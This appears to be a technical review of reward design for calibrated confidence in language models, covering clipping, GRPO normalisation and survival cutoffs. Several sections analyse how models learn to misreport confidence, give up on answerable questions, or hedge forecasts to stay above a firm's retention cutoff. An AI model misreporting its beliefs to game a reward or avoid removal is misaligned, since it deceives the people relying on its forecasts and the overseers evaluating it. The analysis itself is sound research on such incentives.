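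At zero confidence, a wrong answer earns 0 under all three rewards. A right answer also earns 0 under the reward of Damani and colleagues, so that reward passes the test. Brier-2 and Log-1 fail because a right answer earns less than a wrong one, −1 under Brier-2 and minus infinity under Log-1.

An agent could also give its best answer some of the time and nonsense the rest of the time, and report its overall chance of being right as its confidence. This never earns a higher expected reward than the better of two alternatives, always giving its best answer or always giving nonsense. An honest agent's expected reward is a convex function of its chance of being right, so it is highest at one end of the range between them.

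Clipping can make the log score safe here too. At confidence c, Log-1 gives 1 + ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the bonus for being right is 1. If reports are clipped at a lower limit of ε, a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one at every allowed confidence only if the bonus is at least ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.001, the bonus would have to be about 6.9 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues get the same effect by keeping the bonus at 1 and dividing the log score by ln 202 (about 5.3), which requires clipping at 1/203.

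They then trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) with these rewards on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and on their own version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random. The percentages of right answers were:

| Reward | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
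| Correctness plus log score (Log-1) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss (Brier-2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness plus log score divided by ln 202 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 51.1 | 39.8 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the drops in accuracy closely match the theory. Log-1, which has the higher break-even confidence, reduced accuracy more than Brier-2 did. Compared with the reward for correctness only, Brier-2 reduced the number of right answers by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

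The break-even points don't fully predict the results. On the hard problems of another mathematics set, BigMath, the model rewarded only for correctness got 32% right, so most of these problems were probably below Log-1's break-even. The Log-1 model still got 27% right. But on DeepMath, both faulty rewards brought accuracy down to almost zero, even on easy problems. This may be because a model that gives up on most questions early in training has little chance to learn to answer them. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when this behaviour appears.

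A designer who adds a log score to a reward for correctness may not realize that this sets a threshold: the model gives up when its chance of being right is below 65%. Giving up when it is unlikely to be right is arguably reasonable, as in the quiz that rewards abstaining. But the model may invent a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, and a user who would have valued a guess with a 40% chance of being right never sees it. The fault can also be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training if the model gives up on only some questions.

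### Rewards that are bounded by construction

Damani and colleagues' reward doesn't need clipping because it always lies between −1 and 1. A right answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on the stated confidence, and a wrong one scores between −1 and 0. Tan and colleagues constructed a family of rewards with the same range for right answers and lighter penalties for wrong ones. They tested three versions, all strictly proper, in which the penalty for a wrong answer given with full confidence is 0.79, 0.59 or 0.17 points.

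The incentive to be honest can become very weak, though. With a maximum penalty of 0.17, an agent that is 80% confident but reports 100% loses only 0.0036 points on average, compared with 0.04 under the reward of Damani and colleagues. Models trained with the 0.17 maximum were nearly as overconfident as those trained on correctness alone.

Turtel and colleagues found something similar when they compared the clipped log score with four other proper rules, training on 7,076 forecasting questions and testing on 965 others. The clipped log score and the Brier loss gave similar results, reducing the calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043 and 0.057 respectively. The weakest of the five rules reduced it only to 0.095. That rule gives most weight to thresholds near 50%, so it provides little incentive to distinguish 90% from 99%. Turtel and colleagues ran most of the rules only once, so the smaller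 differences may be due to chance.

Some recent systems use a reward that looks even simpler. Antunes and colleagues discuss one from an open reimplementation of Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a list of options. The model draws one option at random according to its probabilities. The reward is calculated by starting with 1 if that option is right or 0 if it is wrong, then subtracting the probability the model gave it. The result is always between −1 and 1.

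Subtracting the stated probability may seem to reward low confidence, but the usual training method for such rewards corrects for this. Suppose the options are "yes" and "no", the model gives "yes" a probability of q, and the true probability is p. The method multiplies each reward by the slope of the logarithm of the drawn option's probability, which is 1/q for "yes" and −1/(1 − q) for "no". Since the model draws "yes" with probability q and "no" with probability 1 − q, the denominators cancel, and the average step in q is proportional to

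(p − q) − [(1 − p) − (1 − q)] = 2(p − q)

The steps therefore average zero only when q = p. Antunes and colleagues show that, for any number of options, the average step follows half the slope of the Brier loss. When the right option is known, they prefer to train on a scoring rule directly because this avoids the noise from random draws. The reward is more useful when a system is told only whether the option it chose was right. For example, a system might send a document to one department and never find out which others would have accepted it.

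The reward isn't a proper scoring rule, however. The training method treats each reward as a fixed number and ignores the fact that raising q lowers the reward for "yes". An agent that took this into account would choose q to maximize its expected reward, which is

q(p − q) + (1 − q)[(1 − p) − (1 − q)] = (q − p)(1 − 2q)

The expected reward is highest when an agent with belief p reports q = (1 + 2p)/4. An agent that believes 80% would therefore report 65%, for an expected reward of 0.045, compared with 0 for an honest report. Choosing among trained models by their average reward would favour models that hedge in this way, even though the training steps lead towards honest reports.

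## Clipping and rescaling rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making the actions that earn high rewards more likely. Engineers often alter the rewards before the agent learns from them, mostly to keep training stable. When the reward is a scoring rule, the agent still earns the highest expected reward by reporting its true beliefs under some of these alterations, but under others it earns more by claiming certainty. An alteration's name is not a reliable way to tell which kind it is, because two different operations are called "clipping" and only one of them distorts reports.

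### Reward clipping in Atari agents

In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. Its neural network estimates the total future reward that each action will bring. After every move, training shifts the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the network's estimate for the next screen. The shift is larger when the estimate is further from this target, so a game that awards thousands of points at a time produces far larger updates than one that awards single points, and a learning rate that suits one game can fail on the other.

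DeepMind wanted to use the same settings for every game, so DQN counted any reward above 1 as 1 and any reward below −1 as −1. This changes nothing in Pong, where no reward is outside that range. But in Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 to 1,600, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016). After clipping, each is worth 1, so the agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size.

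Reward clipping can also hide a risk. Suppose a move gains 1 point nine times in ten and loses 100 points one time in ten. It loses 9.1 points on average, but if the loss is clipped to 1 point, the move appears to gain 0.8 on average.

van Hasselt and his coauthors replaced the clip with a method called PopArt. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the values the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on rescaled versions of them. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions, measured in the game's own points, stay the same. Without either method, the typical size of an update varied by a factor of more than a million across games. With clipping the factor was almost 10,000, and with PopArt it was under 100.

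The PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher than the clipped agent, which received the same reward for a ghost as for a pellet. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games. The median improvement was only 0.4% and the mean was 34%, so a few games with large gains account for most of the average. In Time Pilot, the PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level, but it scored less in the long run than the clipped agent, which shot at anything that moved. Both agents took into account only the next dozen or so seconds, so the PopArt agent counted the mothership's large reward but not the points it would lose later.

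In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) later trained a different type of agent on the 57 Atari games with clipped rewards, with PopArt and with raw rewards. The agent trained on raw rewards did very badly. Clipping did significantly better than PopArt overall, although PopArt did much better on several games, such as Centipede, where the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy. Hessel and colleagues suggest that collecting rewards frequently is a good rule of thumb in many Atari games.

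A later experiment on 28 simulated control tasks compared an agent that used all the usual Atari shortcuts, including clipping, with one that replaced them all with adaptive methods. The adaptive agent did much better, but this is weak evidence that clipping is harmful, because rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, where clipping has no effect.

Other methods shrink large values without a hard limit. *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2018) keeps the raw rewards but compresses the agent's estimates of future reward, using a function by Pohlen and colleagues that grows roughly like a square root. In Pac-Man, for example, eating a ghost is still worth more than eating a pellet, but by a smaller margin.

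### Putting a scoring rule through the clip

None of these agents reported probabilities, but the same code can process any reward, including a score for a forecast. PopArt's rescaling would not distort the forecast, provided its statistics change slowly, because the rescaling is the same whether or not the event happens.

Clipping rewards at −1 caps the log score's penalty very tightly. The cap applies whenever the agent gave the actual outcome a probability below about 36.8%, since ln 0.368 is about −1. An agent that claims certainty loses 1 point if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, so its expected score is −(1 − p), where p is its actual belief that it is right. If that belief is 60%, the agent expects −0.40 from claiming certainty and −0.67 from reporting honestly.

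With a cap this tight, an agent that believes an outcome is more than 50% likely gets a higher expected score by reporting certainty than by reporting its actual belief. Even at exactly 50%, reporting certainty in either outcome gives an expected score of −0.5, compared with −0.69 for reporting 50%.

The negative of the Brier loss already lies between −1 and 0, so clipping at −1 doesn't change it. But if a designer multiplies it by five, perhaps to give forecasting more weight relative to another reward, the clip acts like a cap of 0.2 on the original loss. With any cap below 0.5, the best report is always 0% or 100%, whatever the agent believes.

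| Reward before clipping to −1 to 1 | Beliefs above 50% for which 100% is the best report |
|---|---|
| Minus the Brier loss | None |
| Minus 1.25 times the Brier loss | Above 80% |
| Minus twice the Brier loss | All |
| Minus five times the Brier loss | All |
| Log score | All |
| Log score plus 1 | Above 69.1% |

It is easy to double the loss by mistake, because Brier's original figures were doubled too. Ye and colleagues train their forecasting agent on the doubled version, with unclipped rewards that run from −2 to 0. Clipping these rewards would give the agent reason to claim certainty on every yes-or-no question unless it considered both answers equally likely.

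The last row of the table is more surprising, because adding a constant to every score normally has no effect on the best report. But when clipping follows, the constant changes which penalties are clipped. An engineer can avoid the problem entirely by scaling the reward to fit the range before clipping. The Brier loss needs only to be divided by its largest value. The log score has no largest penalty, but if reports are limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%, its worst value is about −6.91, and dividing by 6.91 brings it into range.

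The compression that de la Cruz and colleagues used would distort reports less. Like a square root, it shrinks large losses relative to small ones. If it were applied to the Brier loss for a single forecast, an agent that believes an event is 80% likely would do best to report about 84%.

### Clipping the policy ratio and dividing by the group's spread

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017 that many language-model developers use, clips the ratio between the model's new and old probabilities for what it wrote, rather than the reward. The model writes a batch of responses, and each receives a reward. A second network predicts each reward, and the actual reward minus the prediction is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

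Writing responses is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates from each batch. With each update, the model moves further from the version that wrote the responses. PPO tracks this for each token (a word or part of a word) by dividing its probability under the current model by its probability under the old one. If the advantage is positive and this ratio has already risen above a limit such as 1.2, the token stops influencing the update. The same happens if the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below a limit such as 0.8. This restricts how far the model can move on one batch, but it doesn't reduce the penalty for a confident mistake.

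Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does not use PPO's value network. Instead, the model writes a group of responses to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. The original version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step usually called normalisation. GRPO also uses PPO's ratio clipping. An engineer who clips the rewards beforehand would therefore have reward clipping, normalisation and ratio clipping in one training run, and could easily blame the wrong one for overconfident forecasts.

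In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) separated the effects of ratio clipping and normalisation by training models on the log score with PPO, GRPO, GRPO without the normalising division, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide.

The simplest experiment had 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had a true probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that the answer to any of its questions was yes. A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model and determined how often it would report each whole percentage from 1% to 99% for each category. With normalisation, GRPO pushed the reports to 99% for every category with a true probability above one half and to 1% for every category below it. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without normalisation.

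An error of 0.239 is about the largest this kind of rounding can produce. When true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they are on average 0.25 from the nearer end, and the reports stopped 0.01 short of the ends.

For a more realistic test, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a large experiment with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given set of other genes in human cells. They tested it on genes whose activity had not been reduced in the training examples.

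| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Accuracy here means how often the model was on the right side of 50%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the fault. The CRISPR figure for GRPO arguably overstates the error a little, since stopping training sooner might have given a smaller one. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the other three algorithms at their best validation scores. They evaluated GRPO at the same point in training, although its validation score had started to fall much earlier, to see where its reports would settle.

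PPO's ratio clipping had no visible effect on calibration. All four CRISPR runs used it, and three were well calibrated. In the synthetic experiment, making ten updates per batch with clipping raised the errors of the well-calibrated algorithms by only 0.002 to 0.003. Tightening the allowed change in the ratio from 20% to 0.1% makes clipping much more frequent, so it should have increased the errors if clipping biased the reports, but they stayed the same to three decimal places.

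This is to be expected, because once training has settled, the model barely changes between updates, so the ratio stays near 1 and the clip has no effect. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for GRPO-style training in general. In its simulations, up to eight passes over each batch with clipping moved the final answers only slightly.

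### Why the division favours overconfidence

The effect is easiest to see with a group of two responses. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model's two responses give it 80% and 90%. The 90% report's Brier loss is lower by 0.03 if the event happens and higher by 0.17 if it doesn't. The honest report of 80% has the lower loss on average, since 0.2 × 0.17 is more than 0.8 × 0.03.

With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as Gao and colleagues point out. Whichever report scores better gets an advantage of 1, and the other gets −1. The higher report scores better 80% of the time, so training makes 90% more likely, and would make 99% more likely still. Proper scoring rules make the penalty for overconfidence large because it is rare, but here it has shrunk to the size of the reward.

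Larger groups keep some information about the sizes, but the bias remains. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's scores if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. Every response in the group faces the same outcome, so GRPO divides by σ₁ in one case and σ₀ in the other. Ye and colleagues show that, in large groups, the average update is the same as if the model were training on an event with probability

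p* = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀)

This ignores the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The target p* equals the true probability p only if the two standard deviations are equal. When they differ, the error is the same as that from multiplying the loss by a different number for each outcome, except that the multipliers depend on the model's current report.

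Suppose the reports have clustered tightly around some value q. Under any smooth, strictly proper rule, raising a report slightly from q gains and loses in the ratio 1 − q to q. The spreads σ₁ and σ₀ are then in the same ratio, and substituting them gives

p* = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The odds of the target are the odds of the current report multiplied by the true odds of the event. If the event has an 80% chance, its odds are 4 to 1, so a model that correctly reports 80% trains towards odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. Once it reports 94%, the target is about 98.5%. For any event with a chance above one half, the target is higher than the current report, so the reports climb until they reach the highest value allowed. This matches the synthetic experiment, in which every category above one half ended at 99%.

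For an event with a 50% chance, the true odds are 1 and the target equals whatever the model already reports. Training then doesn't pull the report towards certainty or back towards 50%, and luck can move it either way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the fair-coin problem, in which a model that correctly says 50% can score worse than one that guessed higher or lower and got lucky. With an unaltered scoring rule, unlucky guesses lose more than lucky ones gain, so guessing scores worse than saying 50% over many tosses.

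The bias is small at the start of training if the model's reports are spread evenly over the whole range, because σ₁ and σ₀ are then equal. In simulations by Bereket and Leskovec with a true probability of 70%, the bias appeared once the reports began to cluster around 70% and grew as the reports became more confident. They found the same pattern for the log score and the Brier loss and suspected that it holds for strictly proper rules in general. The calculation above supports this when the reports are tightly clustered.

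The division has less predictable effects on questions with three or more possible answers. Ye and colleagues show that it can make a forecast more confident, flatten it or move probability between answers, depending on how much the scores vary under each outcome. It makes the forecast more confident if the scores vary least when the most likely answers turn out to be right.

### Forecasting real events

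Training on news and prediction markets has produced the same overconfidence. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier loss. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 0.1 or above 0.9, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. In one response the model wrote that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, the share of forecasts in these extreme ranges fell to 7.9%.

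Extreme forecasts can be reasonable, since some questions on Polymarket are nearly settled. But removing the division also led the model to sometimes switch between English and Chinese or write gibberish. Turtel and colleagues then added penalties for such text and trained on 100,000 more questions, after which 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges. On 1,265 later questions, a model trained without the division had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the original model and 0.043 for the market's own prices. The penalties and extra questions could also have helped, so we can't tell from this comparison how much removing the division contributed.

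Ye and colleagues ran the cleanest test on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and forecast events. They tried two reward rules, each with and without the division, and kept everything else the same within each pair of runs. The results below use Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better, and the log score, where higher is better.

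| Training reward | Division | Brier loss | Log score | Unusable forecasts out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log score | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log score | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Unusable forecasts received the worst possible score, which exaggerates the gap in the first pair. That can't explain the gap in the second pair, where both runs had about equally few unusable forecasts. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were usable in both runs of a pair, the division still made both scores significantly worse, while accuracy hardly changed. It mostly worsened calibration, and the forecasts were too confident. The untrained model had a Brier loss of 0.731 on the same benchmark, so training with the division apparently made its probabilities worse.

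Several forecasting projects in 2026 have dropped the division for this reason. In their comparison of five scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues subtract only the group's mean, so the size of each update still depends directly on the scoring rule. They also leave out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, because it makes the model trade forecast quality against staying close to its old behaviour. Leaving out the penalty may matter less, since Bereket and Leskovec kept a small one and still got good calibration. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also omits the division, because it could magnify small differences in the Brier loss and make training unstable.

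Dividing by the standard deviation helps in other tasks. *Learning to Correct* (2026), a study of models that get several attempts at a problem, found that it helped three training methods learn a maze task from fewer examples, and kept it. A maze has no random outcome for the model to predict, so each group has one standard deviation instead of one for each way a forecast event could turn out, and the division mainly changes how much each maze counts in training. The division also protects against unusually large rewards, but this is less important for forecasters trained on the Brier loss, which is bounded.

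Under ordinary scoring rules, each forecast's score depends only on that forecast and the outcome. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's mean from such scores leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged. This is no longer true if a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. Gao and colleagues studied rewards meant to make a model give each answer to an opinion question as often as people do. These rewards are higher for popular answers, but lower when another response in the group gives the same answer. In a group of two, a match lowers both rewards equally, so subtracting the mean cancels the penalty and leaves only the bonus for popularity.

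As predicted, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, even though training left out the division by the standard deviation. Its squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after. When training instead credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

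## Reporting to stay above a fixed cutoff

A cutoff on total score can give forecasters a reason to misreport even when the evaluator uses the Brier loss unmodified. Suppose a firm adds up an agent's losses over a set of questions and, after the last one, keeps the agent if the total is at most T. An agent that cares only about being kept is indifferent to how far its total falls above or below T. It therefore chooses the reports that give it the best chance of a total of T or less, and these often differ from its beliefs. If the firm instead checked the total after every question, the agent would also have to manage its remaining margin below T.

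Engineers can train an agent directly to stay above a cutoff. *R2L* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that maximizes the chance that an agent's total reward exceeds a threshold, instead of maximizing its average total reward.

### Two events and three cutoffs

An agent believes that two independent events are each 80% likely. By its beliefs, there is a 64% chance that both happen, a 32% chance that exactly one does, and a 4% chance that neither does. If the agent reports 80% for each, it loses 0.04 on an event that happens and 0.64 on one that doesn't. Its total loss is 0.08 if both happen, 0.68 if exactly one does, and 1.28 if neither does.

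If T is 0.5, the honest agent survives only when both events happen, which is 64% of the time. An agent that reports 50% twice loses 0.25 on each event whatever happens, so its total is 0.5 and it always survives. Its average total loss is higher than the honest agent's, 0.5 against 0.32, but the firm doesn't reward a lower average.

If T is 0.25, reporting 50% on both events fails. But the agent can report 100% on one event and 50% on the other. Its total is 0.25 if the first event happens, so it survives 80% of the time, compared with 64% if it reports honestly. It therefore overstates its confidence in one event and understates it in the other, although it believes both are equally likely.

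If T is 0.07, an honest agent never survives, because its best possible total is 0.08. An agent that reports 100% twice gets a total of zero when both events happen, so it survives 64% of the time.

The full range of cutoffs looks like this, with each range including its lower end:

| Allowed total loss | Honest agent survives | Best possible survival | Reports that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
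| Under 0.08 | 0% | 64% | 100% and 100% |
| 0.08 to 0.25 | 64% | 64% | 100% and 100%, or honest reports |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 64% | 80% | 100% and 50% |
| 0.5 to 0.68 | 64% | 100% | 50% and 50% |
| 0.68 to 1.28 | 96% | 100% | 50% and 50% |
| 1.28 or more | 100% | 100% | 50% and 50%, or honest reports |

### Covering the likeliest outcomes

You can read the whole table off a square. The horizontal position is the agent's report for the first event, and the vertical position is its report for the second. The four corners are the possible outcomes, and the total Brier loss is the squared distance from the agent's point to the corner for the actual outcome. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) uses this picture to study contests, where the forecaster whose point is closest to that corner wins.

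Under a cutoff, the agent survives if the true corner is within √T of its point, so it chooses the point whose surrounding disc of radius √T covers the most probability. At T = 0.5 the radius is about 0.71, just enough to reach all four corners from the centre. At T = 0.25 it is 0.5, which reaches two corners from the middle of a side. Any smaller disc covers at most one corner, so the agent picks the most likely one. With more questions, the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube and the disc a ball, but the problem is the same.

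The agent often has some freedom in where to put the disc. At T = 0.07 the disc's radius is about 0.265 and the honest point is about 0.283 from the nearest corner, so the agent has to move only slightly to cover that corner. Reporting 82% twice gives the same 64% chance of survival as claiming certainty. The agent has to move all the way to the corner only as T approaches zero.

Statisticians have studied the same problem for forecasts of a single quantity. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) considers a forecaster who receives a fixed penalty for missing by more than some tolerance and no penalty otherwise. The best forecast is the midpoint of the interval most likely to contain the true value, among intervals twice as wide as the tolerance, since a miss can fall on either side. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the idea using a ball around the estimate, and shows that as the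 ball shrinks, the best estimate becomes the most likely value. For the two events, that value is a corner, so under a very strict cutoff, the agent's reports show which outcomes it thinks are more likely but not by how much.

If an agent cares only about being hired, an evaluator may learn only which outcome of an event the agent considers more likely. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) models an employer who watches a forecaster's reports before an election and then decides whether to hire. Good forecasters receive more accurate information, and the employer could identify them by the consistency of that information if the employer could see it. But the employer sees only the reports, and a bad forecaster can fake consistent ones. Among hiring rules that don't use chance, the best is to request a single prediction at a well-chosen time and hire the forecaster if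 it is right. The forecaster then sincerely names the outcome it considers more likely, but has no reason to reveal how likely it thinks that outcome is.

Some language-model training also uses strict filters on single forecasts. To build training data, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) kept only model outputs with a lower Brier loss than the human crowd's. Suppose the crowd correctly says 80%. An output of 80% ties with the crowd, so it never passes, while an output of 85% passes whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time. The paper warns that this filter can make the trained model overconfident. To counter this, it excluded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with the crowd's forecast. Of 73,632 outputs, 13,253 remained.

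Whether a cutoff favours a bold forecaster can depend on where it is set. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) generated pairs of forecasts for the same question and trained models to prefer the one closer to the outcome. For one 14-billion-parameter model, the average Brier loss on 2,300 later questions fell from 0.212 to 0.197, but the losses became more spread out. The share of forecasts with a loss under 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, while the share with a loss above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. A strict cutoff of 0.05 on each forecast's loss would therefore favour the trained model by 10 percentage points, while a lenient cutoff of 0.5 would favour the original by 1 point.

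### Giving up some average for a steadier total

With many questions, the agent can no longer list the outcomes easily, but it can work with the mean and variance of its loss. For a belief p and a report r, the loss is (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. The mean is the one derived earlier for the Brier loss:

mean loss = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The two possible losses differ by r² − (1 − r)² = 2r − 1. The variance of a quantity with two possible values is the square of their difference multiplied by both probabilities, so

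variance of the loss = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)²

A misreport of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the mean loss, but it changes the variance a lot. If an agent with a belief of 80% reports 79%, the variance falls nearly 7%, from 0.0576 to 0.0538. Reporting 81% instead raises it by a similar amount. An agent can therefore make its total steadier or more erratic with little increase in its mean loss, and one of these changes usually improves its chance of staying above a cutoff.

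Suppose there are n questions, all with the same belief p, and write a for the allowed average loss, T/n. If the total loss follows roughly a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of survival depends only on how many standard deviations separate the expected total from the cutoff:

z = √n × (a − mean loss) / (standard deviation of the loss)

A higher z means a better chance of staying above the cutoff. *Safety Third* (2015) explains that investors use a similar ratio, Roy's safety-first criterion, to limit the chance of a return below some disastrous level.

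Suppose an agent has a belief of 80% on each of 25 questions. If it reports honestly, its expected mean loss is 0.16. If the firm allows a mean loss of up to 0.20, that cutoff is 0.83 standard deviations above the expected loss, and the honest agent survives about 80% of the time. The best single number to report on every question is about 72%. Reporting it raises the expected mean loss to 0.166 but cuts the standard deviation by a quarter, which increases the survival rate to 83%.

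If the firm allows only 0.12, the honest agent expects to fail and survives about 20% of the time. Because it expects to miss the cutoff, a more variable total improves its chance of surviving. The best common report is now about 86%, which raises survival to 22%.

Agents generally hedge when their expected loss from honest reporting is below the allowed loss, and extremise when it is above. If the two are equal, honesty is best under the normal approximation. But an evaluator can't set every agent's cutoff at that point without already knowing how well each can forecast.

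Biologists have a version of this rule for birds. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) reviews a model in which a small bird must finish a winter day with enough energy to survive the night. The bird should choose a steady source of food if its average intake is above the amount it needs, and a variable source if it is below. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the experiment that began this research, in which yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. The birds preferred the constant feeder when they had plenty of energy and the varying one when they were short of it.

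The evidence from animals is mixed, however, and two reviews that Lim and colleagues discuss found weak support for the rule. Lim and colleagues respond that following the rule helps a lot only near the threshold. A bird with far more food than it needs will survive whichever feeder it chooses, so natural selection only weakly favors the rule in that case. The forecaster also has to accept a slightly worse average to change its variance, while the juncos' two feeders had equal averages.

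### A report that depends on the cutoff and not on the belief

To find the best common report, set the slope of z with respect to r to zero. Everything involving p cancels, which leaves

r(1 − r) = a

For a = 0.20, the solution above one half is 72.4%, and for a = 0.12 it is 86.1%. So with 0.20 allowed, an agent that believes 95% on every question should hedge by reporting 72%, and one that believes 65% should extremise to the same figure. A reader can learn only the cutoff and which side of 50% the beliefs are on from these forecasts.

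This seems odd until you count misses, meaning events that the agent thought likelier than not but that didn't happen. An agent that gives the same report r every time loses r² on a miss and (1 − r)² on a hit, so the number of misses settles whether it survives. It stays within the cutoff if the share of misses is at most

(a − (1 − r)²) / (2r − 1)

The agent's belief affects how many misses it should expect, but it doesn't appear in this formula. Whatever it believes, every agent does best with the report that allows the most misses. The formula reaches its maximum, 1 − r, when r(1 − r) = a. When a = 0.20, reporting 72.4% lets the agent miss 27.6% of the questions, while reporting 80% lets it miss 26.7%.

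Beliefs do matter when they vary between questions. Suppose the agent's belief is 60% on half the questions and 90% on the other half, and the firm allows an average loss of 0.20. Under the normal approximation, the best reports are about 56% and 81%. The agent hedges on both, but more on the questions where it is more confident, because those contribute most of the variance in its loss.

The same equation shows which questions an agent would rather avoid. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) considers forecasters who want a low average Brier loss and can choose what to forecast. If a forecaster's average loss is p(1 − p), any question with a probability between p and 1 − p is expected to raise it, even if the forecaster knows that probability exactly. A forecaster with an average loss of 0.20 would therefore skip questions with probabilities between about 28% and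 72%. A firm that lets agents choose their questions may get few forecasts on the most uncertain ones.

### What more questions change

In this model, a longer record doesn't change which report has the highest z if the allowed average stays the same, though people often assume that a long enough record makes misreporting pointless. The number of questions enters z only through the factor √n, which multiplies every report's z equally, so the report with the highest z on 25 questions also has the highest z on 400. The number of questions does change how much the agent gains by using that report.

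| Questions | Survival with 0.20 allowed: honest | Survival with 0.20 allowed: report 72% | Survival with 0.12 allowed: honest | Survival with 0.12 allowed: report 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 95% | 97% | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| 400 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 0.04% | 0.12% |

Luck averages out over a long record, so safe agents almost always survive and endangered ones almost never do. A better z therefore hardly changes either group's chance of survival. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* finds a similar pattern for investors trying to beat a target above their expected return. Their chance of success shrinks exponentially as the period gets longer, but their best position stays the same.

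The gain looks larger as a ratio, since hedging cuts the safe agent's chance of removal over 400 questions to about a sixth, although the normal approximation is rough that far from the average. An agent that gives heavy weight to a tiny risk of removal would therefore still have a reason to hedge. For a learner that picks up habits only from removals that occur in training, the incentive would probably be too weak to have a noticeable effect.

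### Counting the misses exactly

The normal approximation also treats the number of misses as continuous, when it is always a whole number. With 25 questions and 0.20 allowed, reports of 72% and 80% both survive up to 6 misses. The exact chance of survival is 78% for both, so the common hedge gains nothing.

With one more question, the difference is large. Over 26 questions, the honest agent can still miss at most 6 and survives 75% of the time, while the agent that reports 72% can miss 7 and survives 87% of the time. Reporting 78% also allows 7 misses, so a misreport of two percentage points cuts the chance of removal roughly in half, from 25% to 13%.

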